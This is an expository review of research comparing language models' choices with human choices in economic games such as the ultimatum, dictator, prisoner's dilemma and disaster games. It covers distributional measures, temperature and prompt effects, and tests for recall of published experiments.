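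Most models also cooperate more than people in repeated games, often by a wide margin. Ten models did so in SILICA. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* found that three of its five small models cooperated more than 87% of the time, whether or not they kept the same partner. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. That study is weak evidence by itself because it has no significance tests and only one 100-round game per model and condition.

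There are too many exceptions to call generosity a general trait of language models. Of the ten models Polachek and colleagues tested, four consistently offered more than people in the ultimatum game, two consistently offered less, and the other four varied with the stakes. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game, although its instructions included an argument for giving as little as possible.

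Models may also play less generously than their answers suggest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated each model's preferences from its answers to separate questions, then used them to predict the final round of several games. Every model earned more for itself in every game than its answers implied. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in a public goods game, where they did well and their partners did badly. Evidence of altruism based on models' answers about what they would do, including in the collective-action dilemmas described earlier, may therefore overstate how generously they would play.

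Unlike people, models often don't adapt their behaviour as a game develops or its conditions change. In Ou and colleagues' one-round trust game, people returned 17% of what they could and the chatbots returned 23–32%. In the first round of a repeated game, people returned 34%, while Claude and Bard returned 17–21%. These two chatbots went from more generous than people to less generous, mainly because people doubled their returns.

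An average over different conditions can hide such a failure. In the October 2026 prisoner's dilemma study, Microsoft's Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. Its average over the two is 39%, close to the human 42%. But its rate was 28 points below the human rate with a fixed partner and about 21 points above it with changing ones. People cooperated more with a fixed partner, whereas Phi cooperated less.

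The disaster game gives the clearest test on recent models, because the researchers varied only the risk. If everyone pays the fair share, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 units with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the risk of catastrophe, so the average payoff is $40(1-p)$. That is 36 units at a 10% risk and 4 units at 90%. For players who care about average earnings, paying makes sense only when the risk is above 50%.

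In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Every model except Grok 4.20 paid about the same at every risk from 10% upwards. When asked separately which strategy would earn more, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini mostly gave the right answer, but they didn't change how they played. Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero. Extreme caution can't explain that, although it might explain paying at low risk, since a catastrophe leaves a player with nothing.

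Models do adapt to some features of a game. When these models played alongside programs with fixed strategies, the program's strategy explained 69–92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk and its interaction with the partner explained at most 5%. Claude Haiku and Gemini also nearly stopped contributing once the outcome was certain. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large moved towards defection near the end of ten-round games, as people do, and that their cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs. The evidence better supports the claim that models often fail to make the particular adjustments people make than the claim that they never adapt.

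**Other shifts are specific to one model.** In the disaster game, Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Grok 4.20 usually contributed almost everything it had, continuing long after the group had reached the target. Even these habits depended on the prompt, as one rewording lowered Grok's contributions to about the fair share. In SILICA, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated 7% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 100%, although both are the same size and come from the same company.

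The disaster game used models suited to running many agents cheaply, so its results may not hold for the most capable ones. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested stronger models on the related task of predicting a person's choice in one game from their choices in others. The average error was 25.8 for Claude Opus 5, 25.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 27.9 for the tiny Qwen3-4B. The differences were larger in some individual games. The three strong models were better than Qwen3-4B at predicting ultimatum offers, with errors of 12–14 against 24, but worse at predicting public goods contributions, with errors of 31–33 against 25. Predicting people's choices is a different task from making choices in a game, but these results give little reason to expect that a more capable model will match people in every game.

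### Is generosity just a sensible default?

One could defend the models' choices by arguing that the human average is the wrong standard for an assistant. On this view, a language model has no use for money, so if a prompt gives it $10 to divide with a person, it can help that person by giving the money away and loses nothing it could use. People keep more of the money because they need it for expenses such as rent.

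Some evidence supports the view that language models choose like a player who doesn't need money but wishes others well. Such a player would accept any offer, because a rejection also costs the proposer their share. GPT-4o accepted offers as low as $1. Such a player should also bargain harder for someone else than for themselves. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, four of the six models recommended offers at least 5 points lower when advising a person than when playing for themselves.

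The disaster game tests the idea more directly. At zero risk, a contribution disappears, so it cannot be generosity towards anyone. Huynh and colleagues first replaced loaded words such as "disaster" and "must" with neutral ones, then also told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

| Model | Zero risk, original wording | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
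|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording made little difference, but stating the goal nearly eliminated the pointless payments by Claude Haiku and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's. For these models, paying a fair share does look like a default that applies when the prompt doesn't say what the player wants. But it isn't a sensible default in this case, because it wastes money without helping anyone. Stating the goal also didn't make most of the models weigh the risk. Only Luna moved from paying little at 10% to paying its full share at 90%. (The researchers tried just one wording of the goal, and they had no version that asked the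 model to maximize the group's money.)

Even if a model gives half because, unlike people, it has no use for money, its average is still 22 points above the human average. The explanation therefore doesn't help a researcher who wants to use models in place of human subjects.

It matters more for someone who uses a model to bargain on their behalf. Araujo and Uhlig assume that a person will accept an ultimatum offer of 25% or more. On that assumption, a proposer who splits evenly keeps 50% when 75% was available, giving up a third of the possible earnings. Some users would be happy with that, and participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's study rated the even split the most appropriate choice for a model acting for someone else. A user who wants to earn as much as possible should say so in the prompt and then check that the model's choices change, since Grok's hardly did.

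## Comparing the spread of choices with human variation

A model that offered exactly 40% in every ultimatum game would match the human average and pass an equivalence test, even though people's offers range from almost nothing to more than half. A researcher has to compare the two distributions to find out whether a model's choices vary as people's do.

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind and was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It used records of 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Of these, 88,595 had played economic games on a classroom platform, mostly as college and high-school students, and the rest had taken a personality test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played every role in six games, 30 times each.

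### The behavioural Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. The behavioural Turing test replaces the judge with a calculation. Draw one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random, and the choice that is more common among people wins. If a share $p_k$ of people and a share $q_k$ of the model's answers fall on option $k$, the model's win rate is

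$$W = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} q_k\, p_l\, \mathbf{1}[p_k > p_l]$$

The last term is 1 if option $k$ is more common among people than option $l$, and 0 otherwise. Two equally common choices tie.

For example, in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 54.9% of people defected and 45.1% cooperated, while GPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time. Because defecting was the more common human choice, GPT-4 could win a comparison only when it defected and the person cooperated. This happened in 3.8% of comparisons (0.083 × 0.451). GPT-4 lost 50.3% and tied the rest.

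GPT-4 did much better in most other games. Across eight roles, it won an average of 45% of comparisons and lost 31%, while GPT-3.5 won 30% and lost 45%. In comparisons between people, each side won 39.5%. Mei and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 passed the test and GPT-3.5 failed.

However, GPT-4's best results came from repeating one popular choice. In the ultimatum game, it offered exactly half every time, although about two-thirds of people offered some other amount. Half was the most common human offer, so GPT-4 won 66% of comparisons and tied the other 34%. In the trust game, it generally sent half its money. That is close to the average in most human experiments, but the human players here tended towards the extremes, and GPT-4 lost 65% of comparisons.

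Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model wins or ties every time if it always makes the most common human choice. A judge who also knew how the model played could identify it by its repetitiveness, and it would always lose.

Suppose that in a dictator game with 100 points, 40% of people give 50, 35% give nothing and 25% give 25. A model that always gives 50 beats everyone who gives 0 or 25, so it wins 60% of comparisons. People playing against each other win only about 33%:

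$$0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.35 \times 0.25 = 0.3275$$

The model scores almost twice as high as people do, but it never makes the choices that 60% of them make. A win rate above the human one therefore suggests that the model may be repeating a popular choice.

The narrow range also affects how to interpret the study's other main finding, that the chatbots were more altruistic than people. Mei and colleagues estimated the weight each player gave to its own payoff and to its partner's. The best-fitting weight on a player's own payoff was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. Many people kept all the money as dictators, but neither chatbot ever did. Leaving out choices like these can raise an average a lot. In the invented game, people give 26 points on average, but those who give anything average 40. A model that reproduced only the givers' choices would look much more generous than people,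 even though its choices matched those of real givers.

In an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei described the chatbots' preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution" and saw this as a limitation in areas such as product design and policymaking. The paper's interpretation is more cautious, because a single person answering repeatedly might be just as consistent.

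### Measuring the distance between distributions

For choices on a numerical scale, the Wasserstein distance, or the average distance that choices must move, equals the area between the two cumulative distributions:

$$W_1 = \int |F_M(x) - F_H(x)|\, dx$$

Here $F_M(x)$ is the share of the model's choices that are no higher than $x$, and $F_H(x)$ is the same share for people. In the invented game, 35% of people give less than 25 points and 60% give less than 50, while the model that always gives 50 has no choices below 50. The distance is therefore 25 × 0.35 + 25 × 0.60 = 23.75 points. Moving people's choices to 50 gives the same answer, since 35% of them move 50 points and 25% move 25.

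The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the survey studies, here with the human shares as the first distribution, compares the share choosing each option but doesn't account for how far apart the options are. If everyone gave 50 points, a model that always gave 49 would have the same KL divergence as one that always gave nothing, while their Wasserstein distances would be 1 and 50. Wasserstein distance therefore suits ordered choices, such as amounts of money, and KL divergence unordered ones, such as saving extra income or paying off debts, because any distance between those would depend on how the researcher numbered them.

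KL also becomes infinite if the model never picks an option that some people choose. One remedy is to mix a small amount of a uniform distribution into both sets of answers. The table compares four players of the invented game, using a 1% mixture.

| Invented player | Average gift | Turing-test wins | Wasserstein distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 50 | 50 | 60% | 23.75 | 3.4 bits |
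| Always gives 25 | 25 | 0% | 18.75 | 4.6 bits |
| Picks 0, 25 or 50 at random | 25 | 28% | 2.1 | 0.03 bits |
| Matches people exactly | 26.25 | 33% | 0 | 0 bits |

The player who always gives 25 is within 2 points of the human average but never wins a comparison. The random player is very close to people on both distances, even though it uses no information about the game except the three possible gifts, so a small distance is impressive only if random choice would produce a much larger one.

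*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses the distance between random samples of 1,000 human choices and the full set to show how much distance sampling alone would produce. This gives researchers a baseline for how small a distance they can reasonably expect. Under the default prompt, the language model's choices clustered on one or two points.

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeat an unpublished 2010 survey about buying instant noodles under 12 different promotions. For each promotion, they compared the models with a harder benchmark, a simple predictor that always gave the human answers pooled over all 12. For the number of packs bought, the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.64 packs for the simple predictor and 1.47 for the best model. Several models were reasonably close to the human averages but still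 did worse than the simple predictor, which ignored the promotion.

The models matched people's choices more closely when choosing between three brands. This comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but is always finite. The best model scored 0.014 and the pooled answers 0.074, so a narrow spread is not inevitable. The prompts connected each promotion to a brand, which may have made the shifts in people's choices easier to predict.

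### Decision models and language models

A decision model is a newer kind of AI system that reads a description, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten decision models with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. Its main results concern Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity, the four decision models that scored highest on a general decision benchmark.

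The experiment had three parts. In a spending survey, the models answered as 1,000 real US households and chose among seven responses to a 10% rise or fall in income. In the second part, they played five of the games from Mei and colleagues, with answers grouped into ten ranges. The third part repeated a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between an ordinary office job and one with different working arrangements, such as working from home, at various wages.

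Each comparison counted in the table is between one of the four decision models and one language model. Some models appear more than once because the researchers varied their settings.

| Setting | Closer to the human distribution | Higher Turing-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Spending survey | decision model in 36 of 36 | decision model in 6, language model in 7, no clear difference in 23 |
| Economic games | decision model in 79 of 80, no clear difference in 1 | language model in 80 of 80 |
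| Job choice | decision model in 36 of 36 | – |

In the spending survey, the four decision models had KL divergences of about 0.24 to 0.43 bits, compared with 0.66 for random choice. GLM Flash and Gemini Argon, at about 0.55 bits, were the only language models to beat random choice. The others scored between 1.22 and 2.47 bits.

In the games, the decision models' advantage is less impressive than the count makes it look. Their Wasserstein distances from human choices were smaller than the language models' by up to 20% of the answer range, but random choice did nearly as well as Perplexity and better than Jev. Perplexity's distance was smaller than random choice's by at most 2.4% of the range, and Jev's was larger by 2.5% to 7.2%, depending on how it gave its answers. The language models did badly because they concentrated on a few choices, and choosing at random is enough to avoid that. The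 decision models' choices did partly reflect which choices people prefer, since their Turing-test scores were 4 to 9 percentage points above random choice. The language models scored 5 to 29 points higher than the decision models, and several beat the human score.

The job choices are better evidence, because a random chooser would ignore the wages. As the pay for the more flexible job rose, the share of applicants who chose it increased gradually, and so did the decision models' probabilities. The language models switched abruptly from one job to the other at a particular wage gap. On average, the best decision model's curve was $1.14 an hour away from the applicants' curve, and the best language model's was $1.55 away.

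Before fitting the human curve, the researchers removed the estimated 25–30% of applicants who had not paid attention and had chosen at random. Almost none of the models showed such inattention. Some human variation is therefore noise, and whether a model should reproduce it depends on the purpose of the research. It probably shouldn't in a study of what workers want, but it should if the aim is to predict how many applicants will tick each box.

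A gradual curve also does not prove that a decision model represents differences between people. A probability of 0.3 might mean that 30% of people would choose an option, or it might reflect uncertainty about which option is best. The two are hard to tell apart when the jobs are almost equally attractive. A dictator game in which most people give either nothing or half would be a better test. A model of the population should put high probability on those two gifts and little on the amounts in between, whereas uncertainty alone would spread the probability over all of them.

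In the prediction task of *BehaviorBench*, more capable language models were not much closer to the human distribution. The average Wasserstein distance was 17.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 18.1 for the much older GPT-4.1. Opus 5 was slightly closer in the dictator game (9.7 against 10.1) but further away for the amount sent in the trust game (26.4 against 21.0).

### Does a higher temperature add human variation?

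If a model's answers vary too little, raising the temperature spreads them out, but it cannot change their order from most to least likely. For example, if a model playing a hypothetical dictator game gives 50 points with a probability of 90%, 25 with 8% and nothing with 2%, then 50 remains the most likely answer and nothing the least likely at any higher temperature.

| Temperature | Gives 50 | Gives 25 | Gives 0 | Wasserstein distance |
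|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 20.8 |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% | 13.4 |
| 4 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 6.7 |
| Extremely high | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.1 |
| *People* | *40%* | *25%* | *35%* | *0* |

The distance shrinks from 20.8 points to about 2, but only because the model ends up choosing almost at random. At no temperature does it give nothing more often than it gives 25, as people do. (The calculation assumes that the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the temperature also affects every word of the reasoning.)

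Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, tested this in an auction experiment. In each of 60 rounds, sellers set a reserve price, the lowest they would accept, between 0 and 100. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each the profiles of 40 people and compared the models' prices with human ones.

| Seller | Average price | Standard deviation | Entropy |
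|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 5.08 bits |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 2.92 bits |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 2.96 bits |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 1.43 bits |

Of the three models, GPT-4o had the largest standard deviation and the lowest entropy, which suggests that it switched between a few widely separated prices. The models' ranking by spread therefore depends on which measure a study reports.

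The prices followed the same course at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The researchers also repeated the experiment three times, and the results correlated at more than 0.99 between runs. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a similar case from linguistics, in which a model at temperature 1 gave the highest possible rating in every trial of one condition. A temperature of 1 doesn't change a model's probabilities, so if almost all of the probability is on one answer, the model will nearly always give that answer.

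The auction data also show that the models varied less than most individual people, not just less than people as a group. Each seller set many prices, so Feng and colleagues could calculate the entropy of each seller's own prices. Three-quarters of people had an entropy above 2 bits, while the simulated sellers rarely exceeded 1.2 bits. A seller who always used the same four prices, one for each possible number of bidders, would have an entropy of about 2 bits.

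Much of the human variation was also systematic. People raised their prices as the number of bidders increased, reaching nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26 once there were four bidders. Adding random noise would make the models' prices more varied but would not make them rise with the number of bidders.

The same pattern appeared in the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. The models' orders stayed close to the most profitable quantity, while people's varied widely from round to round. Telling the models to seek or avoid risk moved their orders up or down, but the orders still varied less than people's.

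The most effective method was to give each model the first half of a real person's record and ask it to continue in the same way. In the auction, this roughly doubled the entropy of the models' prices and reduced the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's prices and that person's prices from 0.62 to 0.31. The models' prices still varied less than people's, and the method requires human data for every simulated person.

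Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, provide the best evidence for raising the temperature. They repeated nine business experiments, including versions of the auction and the newsvendor problem, and tried temperatures from 0.5 to 4 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Higher temperatures generally brought its answers closer to people's. The best combination of temperature and other sampling settings reduced the Wasserstein distance by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment.

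The auction study never went above a temperature of 1, so this doesn't contradict it. The extra randomness also didn't eliminate the effects found in the original experiments. In six of the nine, the model reproduced them about as often at high temperatures as at low ones, counting only completed runs.

But above a temperature of 1.5, the share of completed runs often dropped sharply because the model no longer gave usable numbers. The researchers allowed three attempts at each answer and excluded runs that still failed, so the remaining answers are a selected group. The best temperature also differed between experiments, and the researchers found it by comparing the model's answers with the human data they wanted to match. Someone simulating a new experiment would not have that data.

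In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), players sometimes earned money by choosing differently from each other. Higher temperatures helped the models do this, but people still did better, even when each model ran at the highest temperature its provider allowed. When the aim was to make the same choice, the models did better than people, and higher temperatures made the models' results worse.

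### Variation that comes from the prompt

Rewording a question or changing the order of the options also makes a model's pooled answers more varied. This variation can look like disagreement between people even when the model gives a fixed answer to each version. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports a clear example in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ.

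In the version with equal prizes, the player trying to match should choose each option half the time. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose whichever option came first in all 1,440 replies. Its pooled answers were split exactly 50/50 only because each option came first in half the prompts. The other five models did nearly the same.

Higher temperatures also pushed the models' choices towards 50/50, whatever the correct probability was. A researcher who tested only the game with equal prizes, where 50/50 is correct, could easily conclude that a high temperature makes models play correctly. Foster avoided this mistake by including games in which one player should choose an option only a quarter or an eighth of the time.

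To find the source of the variation, a researcher can compare how much answers vary within each version of the prompt and between versions. If most of the variation is between versions, the spread of the pooled answers does not show how much people vary, even though averaging the answers removes the effect of format. An exception is when the versions describe different people, since people with different backgrounds may choose differently.

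Asking a model to vary its own choices doesn't work either. Foster told six models to choose one option with a stated probability, such as one in three, and started a new conversation for each choice. With reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely option every time unless the two were equally likely, and the other models almost always did. When the models could see their earlier choices, they often alternated or filled a quota. Gemma 4, told to choose an option a third of the time, chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Independent random choices would do so in about 12 of the 48.

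Giving the models access to a random number generator largely solved this problem, reducing their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. A researcher who knows what share of people make each choice can therefore reproduce the human spread easily, but learning those shares is usually the purpose of the study.

A model's choices vary too little only if people's choices in the same task vary more, so concentrated answers are sometimes accurate. In the matching game with the most unequal prizes, 96% of people in the original experiment chose the option with the large prize. The six models did so 95% to 99.7% of the time when they reasoned.

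### How often researchers check the spread

Suppose half the responders in an ultimatum game accept any offer and the other half insist on at least 50 points out of 100. Their average minimum is about 25. A model with a fixed minimum of 25 matches this average, but it accepts every offer of 30, which half the people would reject, and rejects every offer of 20, which half would accept. Anyone who used the model to choose an offer would misjudge the risk of rejection, which is one half in both cases.

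Many studies would miss a difference in spread between simulated and human choices because they don't measure it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation papers that were highly cited or came from leading AI conferences. Fourteen compared their results with human data or other evidence about real behaviour, and all of these checked the average. Only nine of the 21 assessed how much the simulated behaviour varied. Seven of those nine found less variation than among people, and none reported that the two matched.

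The gap was largest among the nine papers on topics that depend on differences between people, such as how opinions polarize or when a market tips. Only four of them checked both the average and the variation. The review is small and its sample is not random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the variation alongside the average, and limiting conclusions to broad patterns of group behaviour if the variation is too small. In their example game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66, but rarely made the many other guesses people made. Its answers could show which guesses are popular, but would overstate how many people make them.

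## Testing whether a choice is computed or recalled from published experiments

A model that offers 40% in the ultimatum game may have derived the offer from the rules, or it may be repeating a figure from the many papers that report it. Models learn from those papers and from textbooks that summarize them, a problem researchers call data contamination or leakage. It matters most when simulating a new experiment, which has no published results for the model to repeat.

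Few researchers test whether a model computes its choice or recalls it from published experiments. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one used new scenarios.

### Why recognising a game proves little

The sharpest dispute about contamination concerns the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs, each proposes a name, and both earn points if the names match. Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of language models settle on a shared name without central direction, as groups of people do. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that the result would look the same if the models were reproducing what they had read about such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times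 each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and stated that players should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that the whole group would converge.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt. Every model they asked also described the game as having a single opponent, although published naming games usually involve a whole population. The models recommended that each pair keep its first successful name. Different pairs would then have kept different names and the group would have struggled to agree, but the groups did reach agreement.

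They conceded that the ultimatum game is more exposed to recall. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the literature as the basis for their choices. But such explanations are also weak evidence, whether they point to recall or computation.

Bin Tareaf asked the twelve SILICA models, outside the game, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict any of the behaviour he measured. A better test has to create a situation in which recalling the published experiment and working from the rules lead to different choices.

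### Four versions of each game

SILICA includes four versions of every game:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Original | nothing |
| New cover story | the story and the names of the actions, but not the payoffs |
| New numbers | the story and the size of the payoffs |
| Reversed incentive | the payoffs, so that the published human result no longer pays |

A new cover story can show whether a choice depends on familiar wording, but a model may still recognise the game's structure. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that any disguise would prevent this. Only the last version has payoffs that favour a different choice from the one a model would remember. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. The naming game rewards players for choosing different names, and the bonus in the 11–20 game goes to the player who asks for more instead of less.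 In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points.

Three of ten models showed a clear sign of recall in the altered prisoner's dilemma: they sometimes defected in the last round, even though defecting in this game only loses points. Qwen3-32B, for example, cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. In the ordinary game, people often defect in the last round because their partner can no longer retaliate.

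### An ultimatum game in which refusal pays

In the altered ultimatum game, the proposer still divides 100 points. To earn the most points, a responder should refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above 40. At exactly 40, both choices earn the same number of points. Human responders in the ordinary game often reject offers below about 30. A model that copied them would therefore make the same choices as one that followed the payoffs, except on offers between about 30 and 40.

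Bin Tareaf first had each model play against a copy of itself, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. He then gave every responder the same nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points) 20 times each.

The next table applies five simple rules to one set of these offers. The last column counts accepting 40 as the correct choice.

| Rule | Offers refused | Points earned | Choices that fit the payoffs |
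|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse below 40 | 6 of 9 | 375 | 100% |
| Refuse up to 30 | 4 of 9 | 365 | 78% |
| Refuse everything | 9 of 9 | 360 | 67% |
| Refuse two-thirds at random | 6 of 9 on average | 337 | 56% |
| Accept everything | 0 of 9 | 290 | 33% |

The first and fourth rules both produce a total rejection rate of two-thirds, so that rate cannot distinguish them. The share of choices that fit the payoffs is a better measure but can also mislead. Bin Tareaf's general rule counts a model as following the payoffs if this share is at least 70%, and a model that refused only offers up to 30 would pass with 78%. The researcher has to look at the rejection rate for each offer.

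Bin Tareaf used those rates to estimate each model's threshold, roughly the highest offer it usually refuses. The arrows show how the threshold changed when refusing began to earn 40 points.

| Response | Models |
|---|---|
| Refused below 40 and accepted from 40 | R1-Distill 7B |
| Threshold rose | Qwen3-14B (25 → 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 → 40) |
| Threshold appeared | Qwen3-32B (none → 30) |
| Threshold fell | Qwen2.5-14B (33 → 10), Mistral 7B (50 → 45) |
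| Threshold did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B |
| No clear threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill, the only model with reasoning training, refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Bin Tareaf counts it as the only one of the twelve models with the correct threshold. This may slightly underrate Qwen2.5-7B. If its threshold of 40 means that it refused offers up to and including 40, refusing 40 did not lower its payoff.

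Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions of the game, even an offer of 10 points in the altered version, where refusing would have earned it 40. This could look like a response carried over from the original game, where accepting always earns points. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B refused nearly every offer even in the original game, where refusing earns nothing, so a high rejection rate in the altered game would not show that they had taken the 40 points into account.

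Qwen3-32B is the hardest case to interpret. It refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had refused. Because 30 is close to the human threshold, Bin Tareaf concludes that the model had memorised that threshold. But the human threshold comes from the ordinary game, where memory should have the most influence, and Qwen3-32B had no threshold in that game. The model may instead have responded to the new payoff and set its threshold too low. Changing the payment for refusal to 20 or 60 points could help distinguish these explanations, whereas testing more offers between 30 and 40 would not. The threshold should stay near 30 if the model memorised it, but move with the payment if the model roughly calculated it.

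The result for R1-Distill also comes from one small model. Bin Tareaf turned off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode, so the test does not show what they would have chosen after working through the payoffs.

### How a shuffled list changed the explanation

Players in SILICA's naming game chose from a list of ten names, so two players choosing at random would match one time in ten. Bin Tareaf counted a name as established when at least 95% of the last 50 meetings produced a match, which meant a group needed at least 50 meetings to succeed. Six models took exactly 50. For the five whose early choices he kept, all of the first 20 meetings produced a match, always on the first name in the list.

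Bin Tareaf first attributed the players' agreement without negotiation to recall. While reading the transcripts, he noticed that every player had seen the names in the same order, so a shared preference for the top of the list would have produced the same instant agreement. His software had also replaced any unreadable answer with the first name.

He repeated the game, shuffling the list separately for each player and replacing unreadable answers with a random name. The five models now needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree, and Gemma 2 needed 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Much of the instant agreement was therefore caused by the format.

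After the list was shuffled, the models that agreed quickly still settled on the same name as before, so list order did not explain everything. They seem to share a preference for that name wherever it appears. They also still agreed much faster than a standard simulation of the game, which needs a median of 2,076 meetings. The exception was R1-Distill, whose winning name changed from A to E, although shuffling did not slow it down.

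A preference for the name A comes from training but not from remembering a published experiment. Researchers who find suspiciously fast or uniform choices should rule out such preferences before attributing them to contamination.

### The 11–20 game, with and without the answers

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) uses the 11–20 game because it is much less famous than the ultimatum game. The study ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models and compared their requests with those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. GPT-4 chose 19 every time. GPT-3.5's requests varied beyond the usual 19 or 20 but did not match the students' either.

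They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no choice in common. GPT-4 put all its answers on 19, the choice of 12% of students. The average of the two shares is 0.56, so the divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\tfrac{1}{0.56} + 0.12\ln\tfrac{0.12}{0.56} + 0.88\ln 2\right] \approx 0.50$$

The researchers then tried to make the models' requests more human:

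| Method | Model | Divergence from students |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| Told to play as a human | GPT-4 | 0.50 |
| Rules in Chinese | GPT-4 | 0.56 |
| Access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | GPT-4 | 0.13 |
| Training on many other human experiments | Centaur | 0.20 |
| Training on the students' choices | GPT-3.5 | 0.03 |
| Training on the students' choices | GPT-4o | 0.01 |

Asking GPT-4 to think step by step, or telling it that the task was important for the user's career, also left the divergence at 0.50. When given three sample answers, the models mostly copied them.

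The last model was the only one whose requests did not differ significantly from the students'. The researchers had trained it on the students' 108 published choices, with reasons they had reconstructed from the paper, so its match with the students came from deliberate contamination. Even this match was unstable. When the researchers repeated the test, the model's requests diverged by 0.06 from its own earlier ones, more than the earlier ones had diverged from the students'.

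To test the models' recall, Gao and colleagues asked each one 100 times to recite the rules of two games. The models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the well-known game of guessing two-thirds of the average, but almost never for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the guessing game. Gao and colleagues suggest that memory may explain the difference.

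This is plausible, but information about a game's rules is not information about how people played it. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet also sometimes got the rules of the 11–20 game wrong, explaining their requests as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. This error may partly explain why their choices matched people's poorly.

In a variant of the game, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. People chose 19 more often under this rule, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their requests. A model's choices can thus stay the same when the rules change, even if it seems to have no memory of the game.

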